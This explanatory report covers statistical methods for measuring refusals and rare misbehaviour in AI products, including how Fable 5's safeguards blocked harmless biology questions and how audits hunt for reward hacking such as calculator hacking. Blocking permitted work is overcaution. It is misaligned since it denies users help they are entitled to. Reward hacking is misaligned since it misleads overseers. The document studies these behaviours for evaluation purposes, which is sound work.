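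Outside researchers can use public conversations, since they can't replay a company's private ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators collected them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats released. Williams and colleagues replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models to see how well the results predicted behaviour in ChatGPT.

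Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, but a company choosing between two models would want much higher accuracy.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Since the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, forecasts this accurate can distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not a refusal rate of 1% from one of 3%.

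The forecasts were worst for behaviour involving tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat has few conversations of this kind. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who knew their chats would become public may also have avoided sensitive subjects, which would make the collection less useful for studying refusals.

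Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the same safety systems as ChatGPT, but an outside tester using the API may get the model without the product's system prompt or classifiers. Outside testers also can't read the models' full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from 3.6-fold to 4-fold. Missing the reasoning should matter less for refusals, which a grader can usually recognise from the reply.

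With a public collection, researchers can run the same test on models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

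### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Reviewing user complaints requires no access to traffic and can reveal a problem within hours. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it after a US export-control order, and restored it around the start of July. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that many users then posted screenshots of blocked or flagged biology questions, including how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly and what the main open questions in cancer research are. A question about mitochondria got a basic answer and a notice that the safeguards had flagged the message.

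Similar complaints had appeared in June. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported that a disease-modelling scientist found the system switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, even when the message was "Hello".

Anthropic's launch announcement put the share of affected sessions below 5%, which gives a very different impression. But it also said that Fable 5 would hand over most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

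Both accounts can be true because the blocks were mainly in a few subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test, can only illustrate this because it is anonymous and unreviewed. It gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
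| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The system blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%, but this figure depends on how many subjects of each kind the tester chose. If 1% of real sessions resembled each of the four subjects with blocks, and the other 96% resembled the subjects without any, the weighted rate would be about 2.9%. That is under 5%, yet the system would still block every question from a school biology student.

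Blocks can also affect the same people repeatedly. Fable 5's classifiers read files and stored memory as well as the latest message, so a scientist whose project files describe diseases might trigger them with any message. If everyone had the same number of sessions, and 3% of users had every session blocked while nobody else had any blocked, the rate per session would be 3%.

Even a low rate produces many complaints when the product is popular. The Register cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million users worldwide. If only 1% of 18 million users had tried Fable 5 once, and 4% of those sessions had triggered the safeguards, 7,200 people would have had a reason to complain.

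Results from outside testers varied just as widely with the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a switch to Opus in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions, but in only 2% of a test of office work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports about 35% for a set of long computer tasks and nearly 100% for the biology and cybersecurity questions used by the testing company Vals AI. The anonymous test had no blocks on computer security, perhaps because its exam questions covered concepts and didn't call for anything an attacker could use. None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary users, because the testers chose their tasks to measure ability.

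The unit of measurement also matters. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that Opus models had produced about 4% of the output tokens in its test of the newer Fable 5.1. This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks.

Neither the complaints nor Anthropic's figure shows how often Fable 5 blocked harmless requests. The screenshots show it happened, but nobody counted the biology questions that got through, and people rarely post a screenshot of an ordinary answer. Anthropic's figure covers all sessions in which the safeguards triggered, whether or not they should have. It also doesn't show how the rate varied by subject or how many users were affected. A falling rate wouldn't necessarily mean the classifiers had improved, because biologists who kept getting blocked might stop using the model.

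To settle the question, Anthropic would need to have people judge a random sample of the blocked requests against its policy. If 4% of sessions contained a block and reviewers found that the system had blocked only harmless requests in 75% of those sessions, it had obstructed 3% of all sessions by mistake. Separate figures for biology would show whether the complaints were typical of that subject.

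Anthropic later confirmed that the complaints reflected a real problem. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), it said it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use it for other work sooner. A retrained classifier reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests. Unless the new classifier misses many dangerous requests, most of the earlier switches must have involved questions that the revised rules allow. Anthropic didn't give the rate of switches before or after the change, so the number of harmless biology questions that Fable 5 still blocks is unknown.

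## What a sample of a given size can show

If Anthropic had people judge a random sample of Fable 5's blocked requests, it would first have to decide how many they should read. That depends on the question. The company might want to know how often the system blocks harmless requests, whether it ever blocks a particular kind, or whether a retrained classifier blocks more than the old one. For a behaviour that occurs in about 1% of conversations, the sample sizes differ by a factor of more than 30:

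| Question | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| How common is it, to within 0.2 percentage points? | About 9,500 |
| Does it occur in 1% of conversations or more? | About 300 |
| Has the rate risen from 1% to 2%? | About 2,300 before and 2,300 after |

A random sample of 1,000 conversations gives about as good an estimate for a product with a billion conversations as for one with a million, so there is no reason to read a fixed percentage of the traffic.

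### How common a refusal is

Suppose reviewers read 50 conversations and find 3 refusals, or 6%. The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and *n* the sample size. This is the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For 3 refusals in 50 it gives −0.6% to 12.6%, although a refusal rate can't be negative. For no refusals in 50, it gives zero to zero, as if 50 conversations had proved that the model never refuses.

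The formula goes wrong because it uses the observed rate to work out how much samples vary. A sample that happens to contain too few refusals gives an estimate that is too low, and also makes that estimate look more precise than it is. The Wilson interval avoids this by considering each possible true rate *p* and keeping the ones that could plausibly have produced the observed rate:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

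If the true rate were 16.2%, for example, about 95% of samples of 50 would come within 10.2 points of it. The observed 6% is just inside that range, so the interval includes 16.2%. It doesn't include 20%, because 6% would then be too far away. Solving for *p* gives both ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

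For 3 refusals in 50, the Wilson interval is 2.1% to 16.2%. The model might refuse one conversation in 50 or one in six.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tests several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. The Bayesian interval here is 2.2% to 16.2%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

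The 2.5-point shortfall comes from simulated scores spread evenly from 0 to 100%, but the approximation is worst near the ends of that range. If a model refuses 1% of conversations, 37% of samples of 100 will contain no refusals. For those samples, the formula gives an interval of zero to zero, which misses the true rate. Its "95%" intervals therefore contain the true rate only 63% of the time, compared with about 92% for Wilson intervals.

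Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for language-model tests, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of questions. But even a sample that large can contain too few refusals for the approximation to be reliable. If the true refusal rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 conversations will contain no refusals 37% of the time. It is safer to look at the number of refusals and avoid the approximation when there are only a few.

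The choice of formula can change a decision. For Haiku 5.5's one refusal in 300 election questions, the normal approximation puts the upper limit just under 1%, so a company with a 1% threshold would conclude that the model was below it. The Wilson interval, 0.06% to 1.9%, extends above that threshold. The earlier range of 0.01% to 1.8% is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

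Larger samples narrow the interval slowly. These are the Wilson intervals when 1% of the sample are refusals:

| Conversations | Refusals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many conversations. For planning, a company can estimate the sample it needs from a guess at the rate and the margin of error *w* that it can accept:

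$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

With *p* = 1% and *w* = 0.2 percentage points, this gives about 9,500.

### Whether it happens at all

A company that finds no refusals may want to know how common they could still be. If the true rate is *p*, each conversation has a probability of 1 − *p* of containing no refusal, and the probability that *n* independent conversations all contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

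$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No refusals in 300 conversations leaves rates up to about 1% open. (A two-sided 95% interval goes a little higher, to 1.2%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.)

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, reports a refusal rate of 0.000 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-flash. The three decimal places suggest more precision than the samples support. Haiku refused none of 200 calls, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. DeepSeek refused none of 141, so its true rate could be as high as 2.1%. DeepSeek's record is also incomplete, and the 2.1% limit assumes that the missing calls were similar to the rest.

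A sample can easily miss a rare failure. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) programmed a software tool to fail at random at eight different rates, then studied how three small models explained the failures. At the three lowest rates, from one call in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the tool never failed in any of the runs. Someone who saw only those results might have thought the tool was reliable. Mao attributed the zeros to too few trials and ran a second experiment with guaranteed failures.

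### OpenAI's registered threshold

The rule of three assumes that the company will notice the behaviour even if it occurs only once in the sample. That is reasonable for refusals, because the grader knows what to look for, but less so for a new kind of misbehaviour that nobody has defined, because a single strange reply among 700,000 could easily pass for a one-off mistake.

Williams and colleagues faced this problem when they audited GPT-5.4's traffic. Along with their forecasts, they registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above a stated rate. They assumed that the audit would find any new kind that appeared at least *m* = 10 times in the sample. They also allowed for up to *M* = 10 new kinds, and wanted the total chance of missing any of them to be at most *α* = 5%. Giving each kind an equal share of this risk leaves 0.5% apiece. The threshold *θ* is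 then the lowest rate at which the chance of fewer than ten occurrences is no more than 0.5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} \le \frac{\alpha}{M}$$

Each term in the sum is the probability of exactly *k* occurrences in *N* conversations. When *N* is large and *θ* is small, these probabilities depend almost entirely on the expected number of occurrences, *λ* = *Nθ*, and the condition becomes

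$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!} \le 0.005$$

The smallest *λ* that satisfies this is almost exactly 20. A behaviour that appears 20 times per sample on average will appear fewer than ten times in about one sample in 200. With *N* at about 700,000, the threshold is 20/700,000, or 0.00286%, about one conversation in 35,000.

The table compares the two rules for samples of different sizes.

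| Conversations | Rate excluded if none contains the behaviour (rule of three) | Rate excluded if fewer than ten do (OpenAI's rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 19% |
| 300 | 1% | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 700,000 | 0.0004% | 0.003% |

OpenAI's rule gives a threshold almost seven times as high for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences. If the researchers had kept that requirement but accepted a 5% risk for each kind of misbehaviour, *λ* would have been 15.7.

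The audit found no new kinds, as predicted, but this result is only as reliable as the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times. If it recognised only half of the occurrences, the threshold would double to 0.0057%. The only evidence for the assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was relatively common.

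A rate below the threshold can still mean many cases. In a product with ten million conversations a day, a behaviour just under 0.00286% would occur about 280 times daily. This kind of check will usually miss much rarer failures. One that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

### Whether one rate is higher than another

A company that changes a system prompt may want to know whether refusals have become more common. It needs a larger sample for this than for the rule of three, because both rates are uncertain. To plan the comparison, it chooses the smallest rise that it would want to detect and the power of the test, which is the probability of getting a statistically significant result if the rise is real. With equal groups, a 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs about

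$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To tell 1% from 2%, this gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 conversations in each group. The two numbers in the first bracket, 1.96 and 0.84, come from the two possible mistakes. With 2,300 conversations in each group, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points, so the company can call a gap significant if it is at least 0.7 points (1.96 standard errors). The true gap of 1 point is 0.84 standard errors above that cutoff, so the observed gap will exceed the cutoff 80% of the time.

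| True rates | Conversations in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | 280 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% and 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Even at 80% power, the test will miss one real rise in five. With only 300 conversations in each group, it would miss a rise from 1% to 2% more than four times in five. The few significant results would also exaggerate the rise, because at this sample size the observed gap must be about 2 percentage points to be significant, which is twice the real gap.

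The company can often detect a change with fewer prompts by running the old and new versions on the same ones. Miller recommends this paired comparison because some prompts are more likely to be refused than others, whichever version answers them, and pairing cancels out that variation. Suppose the new version refuses everything the old one refused, plus another 1% of prompts. About 780 prompts are then enough for 80% power, because six changed decisions in the same direction are statistically significant. If the versions' refusals are unrelated, many prompts change in each direction, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

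(Miller's own example understates the benefit. For two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, he says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.)

### The 0.38% figure

Anthropic compared refusals with and without its Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The test used 5,000 conversations drawn at random from users of claude.ai's free and Pro plans. With classifiers enforcing a set of rules on chemical weapons, the refusal rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by 0.38 percentage points, which is 19 of the 5,000 conversations.

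Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but there may still have been a real rise. Suppose the model refused 50 of the 5,000 conversations (1%) without the classifiers and 69 (1.38%) with them. If these were two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a fall of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.8 points. A test of this size would detect a real rise of 0.38 points only about 42% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 12,800 conversations in each group.

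A paired analysis might have settled the question. Sharma and colleagues computed the error bars from each system's refusal rate separately, which ignores any link between the two sets of results. If the only change was that the classifiers blocked 19 replies that users would otherwise have received, all 19 decisions changed in the same direction, and chance is not a plausible explanation. Only the size of the rise would then be uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 0.24 to 0.59 percentage points. If the model wrote new replies for the second test, some conversations could have changed in each direction, and the result would be less clear. Even so, a program that can only block replies very likely caused at least some extra refusals.

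Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced an improved system in 2026, omits this caveat and says that the original classifiers led to "a 0.38% increase in refusal rates on harmless queries". A reader could take this as a relative increase, such as from 1% to 1.0038%, but it was an increase of 0.38 percentage points. The paper also assumes that the queries were harmless. The 5,000 conversations were a random sample of all traffic, so a few of the extra refusals may have been correct.

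The new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which Anthropic describes as a drop of 87%. That calculation treats the earlier rise of 0.38 percentage points as the old classifiers' refusal rate, which is fair if both figures count only the refusals that the classifiers added. But the interval for that rise was 0.24 to 0.59, so the drop could be from 79% to 92%. The wider interval for separate samples doesn't establish that there was a drop at all.

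Several other things changed between the two measurements, including the model and the period. The first figure is a share of conversations. If the second is a share of messages, and an average conversation has five of them, 0.05% of messages could mean up to 0.25% of conversations. The false-positive rate also depends on which rules are enforced. Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method to enforce a different set of rules and got a rate of about 1.74% on claude.ai traffic, more than four times the 0.38%. The new system probably refuses fewer harmless requests, but the evidence doesn't support a figure nearly as precise as 87%.

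### Repeated users and similar prompts

All of these calculations assume that each conversation provides new information. If a biologist's stored memory triggers a classifier in every conversation, ten conversations with that biologist say little more about the refusal rate across users than one does. Statisticians call such a group of related cases a cluster. For clusters of equal size, a sample of *n* cases is worth about

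$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (c-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where *c* is the number of cases in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. Suppose a company samples 1,000 conversations, ten from each of 100 users. If conversations by the same user are no more alike than any others, *ρ* is 0 and the sample is worth the full 1,000. If each user gets either refusals every time or none, *ρ* is 1 and it is worth 100. At *ρ* = 0.3 it is worth about 270, so ten refusals in the 1,000 conversations give an interval of about 0.3% to 3.1%, where the ordinary Wilson calculation would give 0.5% to 1.8%.

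The rule of three needs the same correction. Finding no refusals in 300 conversations excludes refusal rates above about 1% if the conversations are independent, but only rates above about 10% if they came from 30 users and each user's conversations were all alike.

Test prompts also form clusters. Miller measured the effect of this clustering in three standard question sets for language models. These sets test ability, but related refusal prompts would cause the same problem.

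| Test | Questions | Clusters | How much clustering enlarges the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about short texts) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times |
| RACE-H (school reading tests) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times |

The information in a sample is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. If someone writes 50 harmless medical questions and has a language model reword each one 20 times, the resulting 1,000 prompts may likewise provide far less information than 1,000 independent ones.

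The usual remedy is to treat each cluster as a unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which tests models on several wordings of each question, repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their wordings, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results shows the uncertainty. The paper also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations were 40 to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

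These corrections need a reasonable number of clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard adjustment for clustering still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters directly was reliable at every sample size they tried. If a company's 1,000 conversations come from eight business customers, the best solution is to include conversations from more customers.

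### More prompts or more runs

Several runs of one prompt are also a cluster. When a tester sends *n* prompts to a model *k* times each, a formula from Miller gives the variance of the average refusal rate, which is the square of its standard error. In terms of each prompt's refusal probability *p*, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{r}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nk}$$

The first term comes from the choice of prompts, since another set might contain more prompts that the model refuses. The second comes from the randomness in the model's response to each prompt. Running each prompt more times reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both.

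Suppose a model refuses 10% of the time on average, and half of the variance in single responses comes from each source (0.045 and 0.045). A tester who can afford 1,000 responses could divide them in several ways:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.7 points |

For a fixed number of responses, using as many different prompts as possible is always at least as good as repeating prompts. A tester who ran ten prompts 100 times each and treated the results as 1,000 independent responses would report a standard error seven times too small.

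Repeating prompts makes sense when new ones are expensive. If experts have to write and check each prompt, the best number of runs is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a prompt}}{\text{cost of a run}} \times \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}$$

In the same example, if a prompt costs $5 and a run costs 5 cents including the label, the best number of runs per prompt is ten. A budget of $500 then pays for about 91 prompts, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Running each prompt only once would pay for just eight more prompts and raise the standard error to 3.0 points.

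Extra runs are also the better choice when the tester cares only about a particular set of prompts, such as 50 questions that a regulator has named. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, so only the second term remains. When the prompts are a sample from a wider set, extra runs soon add little. With 100 prompts, going from one run to ten reduces the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.2, but further runs cannot bring it below 2.1.

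Setting the temperature to 0 would remove the randomness, but Miller advises against it because it can also change the average. Suppose each decision depends on a single token, and the prompts' refusal probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between one third and 1. Moving to temperature 0 would raise the refusal rate from 67% to 75%, because the model would then refuse every prompt with a probability above one half.

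### Many topics in one sample

The 0.38-point rise could hide a serious problem in one topic, just as Fable 5's overall rate hid one in biology. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions. If 50 of the 5,000 conversations had been about chemistry, and all 19 extra refusals had occurred in those 50, the classifiers would have blocked 38% of the chemistry conversations.

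A company therefore has good reason to break its results down by topic, but each topic has only a small part of the sample. If 5,000 conversations are divided equally among 50 topics, each topic has 100, so finding no refusals in a topic excludes only refusal rates above 3%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that having a large test overall doesn't justify using a method that needs large samples on small parts of it. They note that some of the 23 categories in FrontierMath, a set of about 300 difficult mathematics problems, had fewer than three problems.

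Chance can also make topics with the same refusal rate look very different. If the model refuses exactly 1% of conversations in all 50 topics, about 18 topics will have no refusals in their 100 conversations. There is also about a 60% chance that at least one topic will have four or more. If one does, a list sorted by refusal rate will show a "worst" topic with at least four times its true rate.

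Testing each topic for a rise since last month has a similar problem. With 50 independent tests at the 5% level and no real changes, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The company can divide the 5% equally among the topics, as OpenAI did with its ten possible kinds of misbehaviour, so that each test has to meet a 0.1% level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 5,000 conversations per topic each month, or 250,000 for all 50 topics, compared with 2,300 for a single test of the overall rate.

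Few companies can have people read that many. To reduce the reading, a company can use the first sample only to choose which topics to investigate, then draw new conversations from those topics. If one topic had four refusals in 100, the company could decide in advance to act if it finds seven or more refusals in another 300 conversations from that topic. It would find at least seven about 95% of the time if the topic's true refusal rate were 4%, but only about 3% of the time if the rate were 1%. The original four refusals shouldn't count towards the seven, because they are the reason the company chose that topic.

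## Estimating failures too rare to find by random sampling

Reading another 300 conversations is enough to confirm a failure that occurs in 4% of them. But if a model gives a wrongful answer in one exchange out of 100,000, a random sample needs about a million exchanges to yield ten examples. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would produce about 1,000 such answers daily. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect that behaviour developers never saw in testing will become prominent at this scale.

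Ten failures in a million responses give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per 100,000. The precision depends on the number of failures found, and reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate takes about 100 failures. If one response in 100,000 fails, finding that many takes about ten million responses. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls sampling on that scale entirely infeasible for long conversations with a language model.

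Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how many failures a test can miss when it collects only one response per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always taking the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. If a grader wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to have failed on 63% of requests. But the grader used in the study flagged harmful answers by Olmo 3 7B to only 17.9% of the requests, so it probably made such errors much less often than once in 10,000 responses.

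### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate how often a rare failure occurs from far fewer responses. The tester draws responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference with weights, as in a stratified sample of traffic, except that each response gets its own weight.

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer to a prompt once in 100,000 runs, and an altered version gives it once in ten. The tester draws 1,000 responses from the altered version, and a grader marks about 100 as harmful. The altered version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give each of these, so each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Together the 100 count as 0.01 failures in 1,000 responses, or one in 100,000.

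The tester doesn't need to know either rate in advance, because the weights come from the token probabilities. If the harmful answer has three tokens, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.00001. If the altered version gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the product is 0.1, and the weight is 0.00001/0.1 = 1/10,000. For *k* responses, the estimate is

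$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *h* is 1 for a response that the grader marks as harmful and 0 for any other, and *p* and *q* are the response's probabilities under the original and altered versions. In this example the standard error is about 9.5% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 11 million responses to match it.

The example works well because every failure has the same weight. Suppose the model also has a second harmful answer, equally rare, which the altered version gives only once in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate is then two in 100,000, and the second answer has a weight of 0.1. About 90% of batches of 1,000 runs won't contain it, and their estimates will be close to one in 100,000, half the true rate. In most of the other batches it appears once and adds 0.1/1,000, which raises the estimate to about 11 in 100,000. The average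 estimate over many batches is correct, but very few batches give an estimate close to the true rate.

Testers can look for this problem by calculating the effective sample size of the failures from their weights *w*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

A batch with 100 failures of the first kind and one of the second has an effective size of 1.2, a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable. But if the second kind never appears, the effective size is 100, which looks fine even though the estimate is still wrong by half.

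Grading errors can distort the estimate even more. The altered version writes ordinary responses slightly less often than the original, so their average weight is about 1.1. If the grader wrongly marks one as harmful, that error adds about 110 in 100,000 to the estimate, over 100 times the rate of the first harmful answer. People should therefore check the responses marked harmful that have the largest weights before using the result.

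Angell and colleagues made their altered versions by adjusting the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output. They kept these versions close enough to the originals to avoid extreme weights. Their estimates generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 responses but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

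The comparison left out requests that had no harmful answers in the direct count, so it provides little evidence about the rarest failures. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct counting.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

A developer who has trained a model to avoid a failure has two versions, one from before the training and one from after, that fail at different rates. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses that difference to estimate the failure rate. The method compares the two versions' token probabilities and extends the difference in the direction opposite to the training, past the older version, until failures are common. The extension is measured in steps, each equal to the distance between the two versions.

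Next, the tester has to decide how many steps to take. ALE generates unlabelled responses at many distances and measures how much the output as a whole has changed, which helps to find a range where the logarithm of the failure rate probably follows a straight line. The tester then labels about 1,000 responses at one distance in that range and extrapolates back:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{target}} = \hat{P}_{\text{measured}}\; e^{-sd}$$

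Here *d* is the number of steps back to the target version and *s* is the slope of the line. In the paper's main example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at a point 5.5 steps from the newer version. If the slope were 1.7, the newer version's failure rate would be about one in 100,000. Small errors in the slope matter, because a slope 10% lower would make the estimate 2.5 times as high.

Finding a slope normally takes measurements at two or more distances. ALE needs them at only one because it uses the token probabilities to calculate how quickly each failing response becomes more likely with distance. The average of these rates over the failures estimates the slope.

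Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates of Qwen3-8B models that sometimes wrote insecure code. In 37 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000, where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of labelled responses. With accuracy to within a factor of three, an evaluator can distinguish one failure in 100,000 from one in a million, but can't tell whether the rate has doubled. Some of the direct counts found only five failures, which is compatible with an expected number from about two to twelve, so part of the disagreement may come from sampling error in the counts.

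The same batch also provides an importance-sampling estimate. These are five of the twelve results for longer pieces of code, where a model could fail in several ways:

| Real failures whose exact code also appeared among the altered model's failures | Direct count, per 100,000 | ALE estimate ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 10 | 0.86 | 11 |
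| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low because the altered model hardly ever failed in the ways the real one did. In the second row, one rare failure with a very large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. Importance sampling was more accurate in the last two rows, where the altered model reproduced most of the real failures. A tester can't calculate the first column without already having the direct count. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

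All of these tests used fixed prompts, and software judged whether the code was secure. Nobody has yet shown that ALE works as well for refusals, which are harder to label.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and devote more of the budget to responses that look likely to fail. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach from physics simulations. The model starts many responses, and the software pauses them at intervals to copy some of those that look more likely to fail and drop some of the others. It then adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

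Suppose a tester starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001. At the first pause, ten look promising and 990 don't. The software replaces them with 500 copies of the promising beginnings, which share a weight of 0.01, and 500 of the others, which share 0.99. If one promising beginning in 1,000 leads to a failure and the others never do, the tester can expect 0.5 failures, compared with 0.01 from 1,000 ordinary responses. Each failure has a weight of 0.00002, so the expected estimate of the failure rate is 0.5 × 0.00002, or one in 100,000. The 50-fold increase in expected failures overstates the gain in precision, because the 500 copies share only ten beginnings.

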